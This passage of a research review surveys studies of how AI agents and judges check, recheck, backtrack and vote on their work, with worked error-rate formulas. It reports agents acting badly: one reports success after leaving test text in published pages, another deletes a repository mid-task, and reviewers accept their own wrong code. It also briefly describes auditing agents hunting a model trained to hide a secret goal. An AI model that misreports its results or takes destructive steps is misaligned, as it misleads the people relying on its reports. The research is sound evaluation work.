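Models have generally been poor at finding the decisive step. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested with GPT-4o found it in only 14.2% of runs. Part of the problem was the prompt, which did not number the steps. When *DoVer* gave GPT-5 numbered steps and the experts' guidelines, the model found the decisive step in 46% of the CaptainAgent runs and 24% of the Magentic-One runs.

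People also disagree about where a failure began. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently marked the failing step and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (interpreted much like Cohen's kappa). Zhao and colleagues report agreement of at least 0.94 on timing, using a different measure, but their annotators reviewed a model's draft, which may have brought their answers closer together.

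The choice of runs limits the results further. Wang and colleagues selected them by annotation batch, not at random, and left out long runs. The Who&When runs still match their full collection in length, but the seven MAD runs are unusually short. Since every run failed, the counts don't measure how often agents recover in general. The CaptainAgent teams also used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may make better use of contrary evidence.

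## Agents that recheck their work: errors found, missed and repaired

A sample of failed runs leaves out every error that an agent caught and fixed in time. Measuring how many errors agents catch requires knowing whether the work was right when the agent checked it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, determined this for ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The agents' checks exposed about six in ten wrong solutions, and the agents fixed about half of those. These agents were checking their own work, so the results apply only by inference to a judge that checks its own verdicts.

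### What a clean check was worth

For each run, a panel of three language models marked where the agent first had a complete solution, then classified what its next checks showed. Luo and colleagues replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests on the result. They could then compare the outcome of the agent's own check with the official test results.

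In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks proofs. When the agent tried to compile its first full proof, Coq rejected one line. The agent rewrote that part, and the proof then compiled.

| Measure | Average of ten agents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% | 49–72% |
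| Error signals that were right | 92.7% | 85–99% |
| Right solutions that got a no-error signal | 90.3% | 87–93% |
| No-error signals that were right | 51.5% | 30–67% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired by the end | 49.4% | 24–76% |

Although the agent's check passed most correct solutions, only about half of the solutions it passed were correct, because just 32% of the first complete solutions worked. Out of 100 solutions, the checks would find no error in about 29 of the 32 correct ones and 26 of the 68 wrong ones.

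A judge's individual findings are usually right much more often than 32% of the time, so rechecking them has the opposite problem. Suppose 95% of a judge's findings are right, and its rechecks detect errors and raise false alarms at the same rates as these agents' checks. Then about 98% of the findings that pass a recheck would be right, but about three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

Stronger agents did not detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 50% of its wrong solutions, compared with 70% for the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, presumably because strong models' errors are harder to see. GPT-5.5 repaired 75% of the errors it exposed, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired 24%. Luo and colleagues emphasise that repair success correlates with final accuracy across the ten agents (0.98). However, the accuracy of the first solutions correlates with final accuracy just as strongly in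 their data, so both correlations may reflect general ability.

An error counts as exposed if evidence of it appeared in the output, even if the agent overlooked it, so some of the unrepaired errors are further cases of unused evidence. The classification covers only the first round of checks, up to the first repair. Accuracy rose by 25 points between the first complete solution and the end of the run, and repairs of errors exposed in that first round account for roughly 18 or 19 of those points. Later checks presumably account for most of the rest. The three models that labelled the runs agreed with human-corrected labels 77% to 87% of the time in a test on 20 runs.

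### Training a model to check its own solutions

Luo and colleagues also propose a training method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation. A smaller student model works on a task until it has a complete solution. A stronger model then takes over in the same environment, checks the solution and repairs any errors. If the task succeeds, the student learns from the stronger model's part of the run, so it practises on the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

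The method raised the success rates of three Qwen3.5 models on TerminalBench by 9.7 to 16.9 points. The trained models also scored 4.5 to 8.6 points higher than models trained on complete runs by the stronger model on the same tasks. Of the average gain of 12.7 points, 5.5 came from better first solutions and 7.2 from better checking and repair afterwards. The trained models turned a right solution into a wrong one in fewer than 2% of runs.

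### When rechecking every step pays

Rechecking can do harm as well as good, and a simple calculation shows how the two compare. Suppose a judge makes an error at each step with probability e and rechecks each step immediately. The recheck detects an error with probability d, and the judge then repairs it with probability r. (In the first section, r was the chance of repair per step. Here it is the chance of repair once the judge has detected the error.) If the step was right, the recheck raises a false alarm with probability f, and the false alarm leads the judge to ruin the step with probability h. The chance that a step is wrong after its recheck is

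e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fh

The first term covers errors that remain after the recheck, and the second covers correct steps that the recheck makes wrong. The table uses illustrative values to show the chance that all 20 steps of a run are correct at the end.

| Recheck after every step | e = 0.05 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| d = 0.5, r = 0.6, no false alarms | 49% | 87% |
| d = 0.5, r = 0.6, f = 0.1, h = 0.2 | 33% | 58% |

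When there are false alarms, rechecking makes the less accurate judge slightly worse and the more accurate one much worse, because the more accurate judge has fewer errors to repair and more correct steps that could be spoiled. Rechecking helps only if edr is greater than (1 − e)fh. With the other values in the table, this requires a false-alarm rate below about 8% when e is 0.05 and below about 1.5% when e is 0.01.

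The terminal agents' averages are close to some of these values. Their detection and repair rates multiply to about 0.30, as in the table, and they raised false alarms on roughly 10% of correct solutions. But those rates describe whole solutions, not steps, and Luo and colleagues don't report h.

The calculation assumes that the judge rechecks each step before building on it. If it finds the error later, it may also have to discard or redo the work that followed. The formula also covers only one recheck per step, and a second recheck may well miss the same errors as the first.

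### Silent misses in chains of requests

The harm from an uncaught error is clearest when later work depends on it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents 20 requests in a row on the same software project. Each request began in a new conversation but used the code as the agent had left it. The benchmark has 280 such chains from 140 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests ran after every request, and the agent never saw the results. A silent miss is a request that the agent submits as finished even though its hidden tests fail.

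The ten agents completed an average of 51% of the chains, meaning that the final code passed all the hidden tests. After a silent miss, the failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points. Some of this increase occurs because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. But much of it is error propagation, since the agents' failure rate on the same requests was 9 to 19 points lower when they started from the developers' own code.

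When the earlier code had passed its tests, agents did only about one point worse on their own code than on human-written code.

### One bit of feedback

Cuadron and Gupta then tried a minimal correction. After a failed submission, the agent was told only that verification had failed and given one attempt at a repair.

Giving this feedback after every failed submission raised completion by 8 to 16 points for each of five models when the agent could make the repair in the same conversation. GPT-6 Astra, for example, went from 52% to 68%. In a separate test, ten models made the repair in a new conversation, as in the main benchmark. Completion rose by 1 to 22 points, but the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agent having to rediscover how the work was done before it could repair it. For six of the ten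 models, the rise in broken tests could be due to chance.

The message came from the hidden tests, so it flagged every error and raised no false alarms (d = 1 and f = 0 in the formula). Even so, the five models repaired only 29% to 45% of silent misses in one attempt. These errors were probably harder than average, because the agents' own checks had already missed them.

A successful repair seems to stop the error from spreading. With GPT-6 Astra, the next request failed 5% of the time after a repaired miss, 28% after an unrepaired miss, and 4% after a request that had passed from the start. Repaired misses may have been on easier projects, so the repair may not explain all of the difference between 5% and 28%.

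Later rejections were less effective than the first. GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its misses after one rejection, but only 54% after eight. It would have repaired 94% if every rejection had given the same chance of repair. When told which tests had failed, it repaired 46% after a single attempt, slightly more than after three rejections without that information. Kimi K3 showed almost the same pattern.

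False alarms did little damage. In tests with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the experimenters sometimes sent the failure message after a correct submission. GPT-5.6 then broke working code in 1.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%. With h at 0.015 instead of 0.2, the first column of the earlier table would end at 48% instead of 33%. Responding to false alarms still took time, accounting for about a third of all model calls when the agents received one after half of their correct submissions.

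This low figure probably doesn't carry over to judges. After a false alarm, the coding agents almost always changed something before resubmitting, and the code still worked. A judge can change a pass-or-fail verdict only by reversing it, so no change to a correct verdict is harmless. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a false note from a supposed expert reversed about a quarter of correct verdicts, which is much closer to the illustrative value of 0.2.

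### Reviewers that barely beat chance

An unsupervised agent would have to get the failure message from itself or another model. Cuadron and Gupta therefore had all ten models review finished implementations. Half of the implementations were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Reviewers could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting the code, and they were right 53% of the time.

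Most of the reviewers accepted nearly every implementation, while the three OpenAI models rejected about half. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong implementations but also 58% of the correct ones, so its rejections barely helped distinguish wrong implementations from correct ones.

The OpenAI models were also more lenient toward their own code, even though the experimenters had removed identifying details from its history. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. A judge that rechecks its own verdict may be too lenient in the same way, because the reasoning that misled it could seem just as convincing the second time.

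The 53% figure is a good guide to how much a reviewer can add to the checks an agent has already done. Nearly all the wrong implementations came from agents that had checked their work and judged it finished, so the sample left out errors that are easy to find. The figure is therefore not an estimate of reviewers' accuracy on ordinary work.

### Four ways to add verification

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to verify their work. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools and decides when a run ends. The designs fall into four layers:

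- Initial instructions tell the agent at the start to run its work and inspect the output.
- Reminders during the run ask the agent to check recent changes.
- Completion gates send the agent back to work when it tries to finish, or shortly before its time runs out.
- Independent review gives the work to a separate model, the critic, which runs its own checks and sends its findings to the agent.

The study tested seven models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. The table gives the range of average gains across the designs in each layer.

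| Layer | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to no added verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08 times |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12 times |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | Up to 1.76 times |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25 times |

With so few tasks, differences of two or three points between designs may be noise. Still, all four versions of independent review improved results on both benchmarks, at little extra cost. Zhang and colleagues also had people compare pairs of visual and interactive products, such as games. Independent review again did best, but much of its lead came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max.

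Agents seldom checked their work along the way. Only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files were followed by a recognisable check before they edited again or finished. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied almost always checked a complete solution, but by then an early mistake may already have affected much of the work.

Reminders nearly always led agents to run a check, though not always the right one. In one task, Kimi K2.7 Code had to fix overlong lines in a document by replacing words with synonyms from a list. After a reminder, it confirmed that the document compiled without warnings. It didn't check whether all the replacements were allowed, and some weren't.

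### A test that exposed a false assumption

Zhang and colleagues compared individual runs with and without added verification. In one pair, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contained an IP address. In the run without added verification, it wrote a pattern that worked only if the address came before the date. The address also came first in every successful test it wrote, so it reported 39 passes and no failures. The pattern then failed the benchmark's test.

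In the other run, the agent made the same assumption and also thought it had finished. It then received a message from a completion gate that an automated check had found the task incomplete. No check had taken place, because the gate rejects all work automatically. The agent ran 26 more tests, which all passed. Then it tried a line with the date first and got no match. It reread the requirement, realised that the order didn't matter, and fixed the pattern, and this time it passed.

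The gate made the agent keep looking but gave it no information about the error. The 26 further tests relied on the same old assumption, so they added almost nothing. In a third run, a critic found the same problem by testing a line in which the date came first. It told the agent which line had failed, and the agent repaired the pattern.

### Tests that changed the result

The other pair shows how a recheck can damage good work. Kimi K2.7 Code had to set up a server that publishes two web pages from two branches of a code repository. In the run without added verification, the agent changed the pages during testing, then restored the required text and passed.

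In the paired run, a message asked the agent to test its work as a user would. The agent added words such as "unique main" to the pages, published the pages to confirm that updates worked, and left the test words in place. It then reported success, but its work failed the benchmark's test. In another attempt at this task, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for a test and lost the script that published the pages. It rebuilt the repository but still failed.

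Zhang and colleagues chose these single runs as examples, so chance could explain why one run in a pair passed and the other failed. But the extra text that Kimi K2.7 Code left on the pages clearly came from its tests.

A judge can cause the same problem. In the example of the outdated results file, suppose the judge runs the program's evaluation script, and the script replaces Monday's 93% with the correct 84%. This destroys the evidence of where the report's figure came from, so the judge might wrongly conclude that the agent made it up. Running such checks on a copy of the files avoids this.

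### Why independent review can help despite poor reviewers

The success of independent review seems to conflict with the 53% accuracy that Cuadron and Gupta found. One difference is that half of their sample was wrong work that had mostly survived the author's checks. The other is that their reviewers gave a verdict, while the critics gave findings that the agent could test. If a critic says that a particular line produces no match, the agent can run that line. A wrong finding then uses up a few steps but need not change the work.

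In one run, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python, and the Python version passed all of the agent's own comparisons. The critic then tried a transaction that would make a balance negative. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the original program left out, which broke the format of the file. The agent reproduced the problem before fixing it.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the critic's independence. The critic, always Qwen3.7-Plus, started with a fresh context and detailed instructions to run the work, while the completion gates sent the agent only a short message. Zhang and colleagues didn't test having the same model review its own work in a fresh context. Showing the critic the agent's full history improved the average result on Terminal-Bench but not on SWE-bench, so hiding the agent's reasoning from the critic may not be necessary.

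Additional review brought smaller gains. On Terminal-Bench, average accuracy rose to 62.7% with one critic, 65.8% with four independent critics, and 66.1% with four successive rounds of review.

### What a judge should look for in a recheck

An agent that rechecks the same evidence can catch a misread number but not a false assumption about what the evidence describes, as in the example of the outdated results file. Rechecking is unreliable even for misread numbers. The thinking models in the running-sum experiment barely improved when prompted to check their totals.

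New evidence can expose a false assumption. In the example, the judge could run the finished program on the test emails. It should consider what it would expect to see if its finding were wrong. An instruction to "look for a more recent result" is therefore likely to help more than "check the accuracy again". The date-first line was useful in the log task because it could expose the error, after dozens of tests that could not.

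A different reader has the advantage of starting without the note that the finished program scored 93%. But it may open the file in the main folder for the same reason the first judge did, and then the two will agree on the same mistake. Asking the new reader to disprove the finding gives it a reason to look elsewhere. If it finds Wednesday's file, it should report the file's location and date along with its conclusion, so the first judge can confirm the discovery.

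Most alarms about an accurate judge's findings would be false, so the judge should probably not reverse a finding on doubt alone. A reasonable rule is to reverse a finding only when a new observation contradicts it, but the evidence for this rule is weak. *Grounded but Not Immune* found that requiring judges to cite specific evidence did little to prevent wrong reversals, although it did not require the evidence to be new or to contradict the earlier finding.

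Developers could measure all five rates in the formula for their own judge. They would need a set of work in which every requirement has a correct label, and they would record each intermediate verdict before and after its recheck and whether the recheck raised an alarm. If they reported only the change in final accuracy, readers could not tell whether rechecking had repaired many errors but changed almost as many correct verdicts to wrong ones.

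## Going back or starting again: backtracking and independent reruns

A judge that discovers a wrong finding still has to deal with everything it built on that finding. It can backtrack, which means returning to an earlier point and discarding what came after. Or a developer can rerun the whole check independently, without including the old findings. Backtracking usually takes less computation, but the judge has to know roughly where the mistake occurred. An independent rerun doesn't require this, but it may repeat the mistake. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on a judge, and most of the evidence comes from agents doing tasks and models solving puzzles, so it applies to judges only by inference.

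### A stack of goals

In *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) added explicit backtracking to ReAct, a common agent design in which a model cycles through reasoning, acting and reading the result. A program keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the agent's current goal at the top.

The agent's model also serves as a verifier. It runs whenever the top goal changes, after a failed action, and after an action that significantly changes the environment. It decides whether the top goal still contributes to the task and whether the agent can attempt it now. After two consecutive failures on the same goal, another call to the model diagnoses the cause. The program then updates the stack:

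| When | What the model concludes | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The goal is complete | Removes it and resumes the parent goal |
| Verification | The goal doesn't serve the task | Returns to the parent goal and verifies that |
| Verification | The goal serves the task but lacks a prerequisite | Puts the prerequisite on top of the stack |
| Verification | The goal is ready, or its readiness is unclear | Lets the agent act |
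| Diagnosis | A prerequisite is missing | Puts the prerequisite on top of the stack |
| Diagnosis | The plan is wrong, or this path leads nowhere | Returns to the parent goal |
| Diagnosis | The fault is temporary | Lets the agent try again |

The program accepts only concrete prerequisites that it hasn't already added for the same goal. It also limits the depth of the stack and the number of insertions, retries and returns, so an agent can't rearrange its goals forever.

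In one run, an agent had to settle the bill for a shared dinner through the payment app Venmo. Its search for a contact failed because it hadn't logged in. The error triggered the verifier, which found that the goal still served the task but required a login. The program put the login on top of the stack, and the agent logged in, resumed the task and passed all ten tests. A plain ReAct agent kept sending unauthorised requests and passed only one of the tests.

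In another run, the agent had to request $13 from someone called Stacy. It logged in, but two searches in a row for her failed. The diagnosis was a faulty plan, so the agent returned to the goal of requesting payment, read the instructions for that function and completed the task.

This backtracking removes subgoals but doesn't undo actions, and the record of what happened stays in the agent's context. In the case of the outdated results file, a judge that backtracked this way would still see its own false note that the finished program scored 93%.

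### Gains and costs

Liu and colleagues tested three models on AppWorld (coding tasks across simulated apps), ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). They compared their method with ReAct and with ReflAct, in which the model compares the current state with the task before each action. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the number of tasks in brackets.

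| Model and method | AppWorld, normal (168) | AppWorld, challenge (417) | ALFWorld (134) | ScienceWorld (211) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ReAct | 17.3 | 8.6 | 81.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ReflAct | 22.6 | 13.2 | 86.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, full method | 35.7 | 30.7 | 87.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no verification | 35.1 | 28.1 | 76.1 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 48.8 | 30.2 | 85.1 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o, ReflAct | 47.6 | 28.5 | 93.3 | 51.7 |
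| GPT-4o, full method | 50.0 | 31.7 | 94.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o, no verification | 44.0 | 29.5 | 93.3 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ReAct | 60.1 | 56.1 | 84.3 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ReflAct | 61.3 | 48.7 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, full method | 66.1 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no verification | 61.9 | 52.5 | 87.3 | 62.6 |

The full method did best in every column for every model, but some margins are tiny. With GPT-4o, it solved only two more tasks than ReAct on the normal AppWorld set. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of this size may be noise.

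Removing verification lowered the success rate in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.6 and 11.2 points. It left the agent below plain ReAct in four of them, and removing diagnosis instead did so in seven. So an agent with only one of these parts can do worse than an agent with neither. Qwen3.5-9B on AppWorld is an exception. The full method gained about 20 points there, and removing either part lowered the success rate by less than three points, perhaps because both parts can insert a missing login.

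Backtracking's contribution is less clear. On AppWorld, agents inserted a prerequisite in 34% to 94% of runs but returned to a parent goal in only 4% to 27%. Liu and colleagues did not test a version without backtracking or report how often the runs that backtracked succeeded.

The extra checks also use more tokens. With Qwen3.5-9B, the method used 6% more tokens than ReAct on ALFWorld, twice as many on AppWorld's challenge tasks, and 2.4 times as many on ScienceWorld. Twice the tokens is enough for a second ReAct run. On the challenge tasks, at most 16.5% of pairs of independent runs would include a success (1 − 0.914²), so even a perfect way of choosing between the two runs would leave them far below the full method's 30.7%. On ScienceWorld, the same calculation gives up to 55%, compared with 47.4% for the full method, so starting again might be competitive there if there were a way to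 recognise the successful run.

### When the verifier is wrong

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken judgments can corrupt the stack, but did not measure how often the verifier was right. The algorithm does show what each kind of mistake would cause.

If the verifier wrongly declares a goal ready, the agent attempts it. When the environment returns an error, the verifier runs again, and a second error triggers a diagnosis. The mistake may then lead to only one or two failed actions. But if the action succeeds and returns misleading information, the agent gets no error message. The judge that opened Monday's results file saw no error, so this method would have given it no reason to go back.

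The result can be worse if the verifier wrongly declares a goal complete. The program removes the goal and will not insert it again as a prerequisite for the same parent. If a later diagnosis names that prerequisite, the program returns to an earlier goal instead, although the agent can still carry out the missing step as an ordinary action. If the verifier wrongly declares the whole task complete, the stack is empty and the run ends, which for a judge would mean giving its verdict too soon.

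A stack of goals also doesn't record which findings depend on one another. If each requirement in the example were a subgoal of the overall check, the program would have removed all three from the stack as complete. If the judge later discovered that the 93% figure was false and returned to the overall check, the stack would not show that all three verdicts relied on that figure.

### How often a reasoning model passes its own bad steps

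*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often a model's checks miss its own mistakes. It analyses 11,718 attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model without tools, at three kinds of puzzle. In ZebraLogic, the model uses clues to work out who lives in which house. In the 24 Game, it combines four numbers to make 24. In PlanBench, it plans a series of actions, such as moving blocks.

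A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled each step as an operation, such as deriving, checking or rejecting a result, and translated its content into a fixed notation. A program then used these labels to build a tree of what the model had established at each point. Because the puzzles have exact rules, the program could calculate whether a new result was possible and whether a line of reasoning could still reach a solution. It marked a step as infeasible if the established results ruled it out.

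In one ZebraLogic attempt, the model rejected a case because it would put Bob in house 5, which a clue forbids. Four steps later, in a different case, it put Bob in house 5. It then checked another clue, which this placement didn't violate, and kept Bob there until the attempt ended. About three quarters of infeasible steps broke a constraint that the model had established within the previous ten steps.

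| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible steps the model never checked | 59% | 44% | 40% |
| Infeasible steps that failed their first check | 5% | 24% | 31% |
| Infeasible steps that passed their first check | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Pass rate among infeasible steps the model checked | 89% | 57% | 49% |
| Repeat checks that reversed a verdict | 0.5% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Reversals after which the model dropped the branch within ten steps | 71% | 47% | 38% |
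| Unchanged verdicts after which it did so | 4% | 9% | 16% |

Here a branch is a line of reasoning that starts from a hypothesis, and a repeat check is one made when nothing relevant has changed since the last check. The low reversal rates aren't necessarily a bad sign, since most repeat checks may have been of correct results. A reversal made the model much more likely to drop the branch, though it often kept going. In some of those cases the reversal may have been from fail to pass, which would make continuing reasonable.

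Li and colleagues also write that "a False Verdict is later flagged on the same node" in 3.1% of false passes on ZebraLogic and 7.3% on PlanBench. "False Verdict" is their own program's label for a wrong check, so these figures may only measure how often the program applied that label, rather than how often the model noticed its mistake. They are therefore weak evidence that models rarely correct a false pass.

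A false fail also seems hard to undo. After wrongly rejecting a workable branch, the model returned to it in about 20% of cases on ZebraLogic and the 24 Game and in 1.5% on PlanBench. When it had left a workable branch without rejecting it, it returned in 43% of cases on ZebraLogic, 71% on the 24 Game and 22% on PlanBench. A judge that writes "fail" may be similarly unlikely to reopen the question, which is a reason to record "not yet established" when the evidence is incomplete.

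The model also re-entered branches that could no longer lead to a solution, returning to them 17% to 34% of the time after leaving, depending on the puzzle. It usually hadn't ruled these branches out, but on the 24 Game about half of the returns were to branches it had explicitly closed. Between 15% and 31% of failed attempts had contained a complete, correct solution at some point, and going back to it would have been better than continuing.

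### How reliable the labels are

The model that labelled the steps agreed with reference labels at least 89% of the time on every puzzle, ignoring minor differences in labelling. But other models had produced most of the reference labels, with people settling disagreements, and Li and colleagues had used the same 120 attempts to develop the method. Four language-model researchers provided a better test by reviewing individual steps. They confirmed 27 of the 34 steps marked as infeasible and 28 of 44 cases of repetition, which includes repeat checks, but only 14 of 44 cases of abandoning a workable branch. The return rates for abandoned branches are therefore less trustworthy than the figures for infeasible steps.

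Mistaken labels could inflate the pass rates, because the model is right to pass a step that is fine. Suppose 21% of the checked steps marked as infeasible were fine, in line with the reviewers' judgments, and the model passed all of them. The pass rates for the real errors would then be about 86%, 46% and 35% instead of 89%, 57% and 49%. The model would still miss many errors, and the correction makes little difference on ZebraLogic.

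A small model made these checks by reasoning alone. The verifier in Liu and colleagues' method receives real error messages, and larger models may check better, so the rates don't apply directly. They suggest that developers should measure how often a verifier passes bad steps before relying on it to decide when to backtrack.

### Pooling separate investigations

A rerun doesn't depend on the judge noticing its own mistake. The clearest evidence that separate runs can help comes from alignment auditing, in which an investigator looks for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour in a model. This resembles judging because the investigator gathers evidence over many steps before reporting a conclusion.

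In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. Researchers tested it on a model they had trained to have a goal and keep it secret. Single investigations found the goal 13% of the time, and the agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When many agents investigated in parallel and an outer agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

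This result supports pooling separate investigations, but it doesn't prove that pooling works by overcoming fixation. Extra attempts would raise the chance of success even if no agent ever fixated. Four independent investigations, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time. If the outer agent combined far more than four investigations, it must sometimes have overlooked a correct finding, or the investigations must have tended to fail together. The result also doesn't show whether a single agent that backtracked could have done as well.

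Anthropic notes that researchers also used this test while developing the agents, which may make the results unrepresentative. A broader test is now possible with AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours that Anthropic released in March 2026.

The outer agent did not take a majority vote, which would have been a poor choice here. If three independent investigations each succeed 13% of the time, at least two succeed only 5% of the time. Voting helps when most runs are right, but pooling evidence can help even when most are wrong, if something can recognise the good finding.

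### When a majority vote helps

Suppose a judge gives the wrong pass-or-fail verdict with probability e, and a developer takes the majority verdict of three runs. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

The first term is the probability that exactly two of the three runs are wrong, and the second is the probability that all three are. At an error rate of 20%, the sum is 0.096 + 0.008, or 10.4%. If all three runs always make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the two extra runs add cost without reducing errors.

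Most real cases probably lie in between. In the next table, a single run still has a 20% error rate, but some of the errors have a shared cause that makes every run wrong on the same case. The remaining errors are independent.

| Cases that every run gets wrong for a shared reason | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong | Limit with many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
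| 5% | 11.4% | 7.9% | 5% |
| 10% | 13.1% | 11.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Extra runs remove the independent errors, but they can't reduce the error rate below the level of the shared ones.

Errors can coincide even when the runs never see each other's findings. Suppose a judge is wrong 5% of the time on three quarters of its cases. On the remaining quarter, which resemble the case with the outdated results file, it opens the wrong file and reaches the wrong verdict 65% of the time. Its overall error rate is again 20%. A majority vote of three runs lowers the error rate on the easy cases to 0.7% but raises it to 72% on the hard ones, because each run is more likely to be wrong than right on those. The overall rate therefore falls only to 18.5%.

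There is some evidence that separate runs make the same mistakes. In the hash calculation by Pai and Xian, seven long runs all skipped the same eight rounds. Voting also helped little with the running sum, where all the answers at a given turn shared the same history. A rerun of a judge should therefore start without the first run's notes, and from a fresh copy of the files in case the first run changed them.

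Developers can estimate the benefit of rerunning a judge by running it several times on cases with known answers and counting how often two runs are wrong on the same case. At an error rate of 20%, this would happen in 4% of cases if errors were independent and in 20% if both runs always failed on the same cases. Agreement between runs on cases without known answers isn't enough, because the runs may agree on a mistake.

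If the first two runs agree, the third can't change the majority verdict, so the developer needs it only when they disagree. If each run has an independent 20% chance of error, skipping the third run when the first two agree reduces the average from three runs to 2.32.

### Where to take the vote

When a judge runs several times on a list of requirements, the developer can take a vote on the final verdict or on each requirement. The choice matters a lot when every requirement must pass. In the earlier rubric of 20 checks, each check wrongly fails good work 3% of the time and misses a defect 10% of the time. Suppose all errors are independent, both between checks and between runs.

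| Method | Perfect answers accepted | Answers with one defect accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 54% | 6% |
| Three runs, majority on the final verdict | 57% | 1% |
| Three runs, majority on each check | 95% | 3% |

Each run rejects nearly half of the perfect answers, and different runs usually reject an answer over different checks, so a vote on the final verdict hardly helps these answers. Voting on each check removes most of these false fails before they affect the final verdict. It lets through slightly more defective answers than a vote on the final verdict, but only half as many as a single run. The benefit shrinks if a single misread file affects many checks in the same run, and it disappears if every run misreads that file in the same way.

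Even a vote on each requirement can discard useful evidence. Suppose three judges check the email program from the first section. Two open Monday's file and pass requirement 1, while the third finds Wednesday's file and fails the requirement. A majority vote would accept the program. Rejecting it whenever any judge objects would avoid this mistake, but then one judge's error could block good work. It would be better for the judges to report their evidence with their verdicts, and then to check the disputed point.
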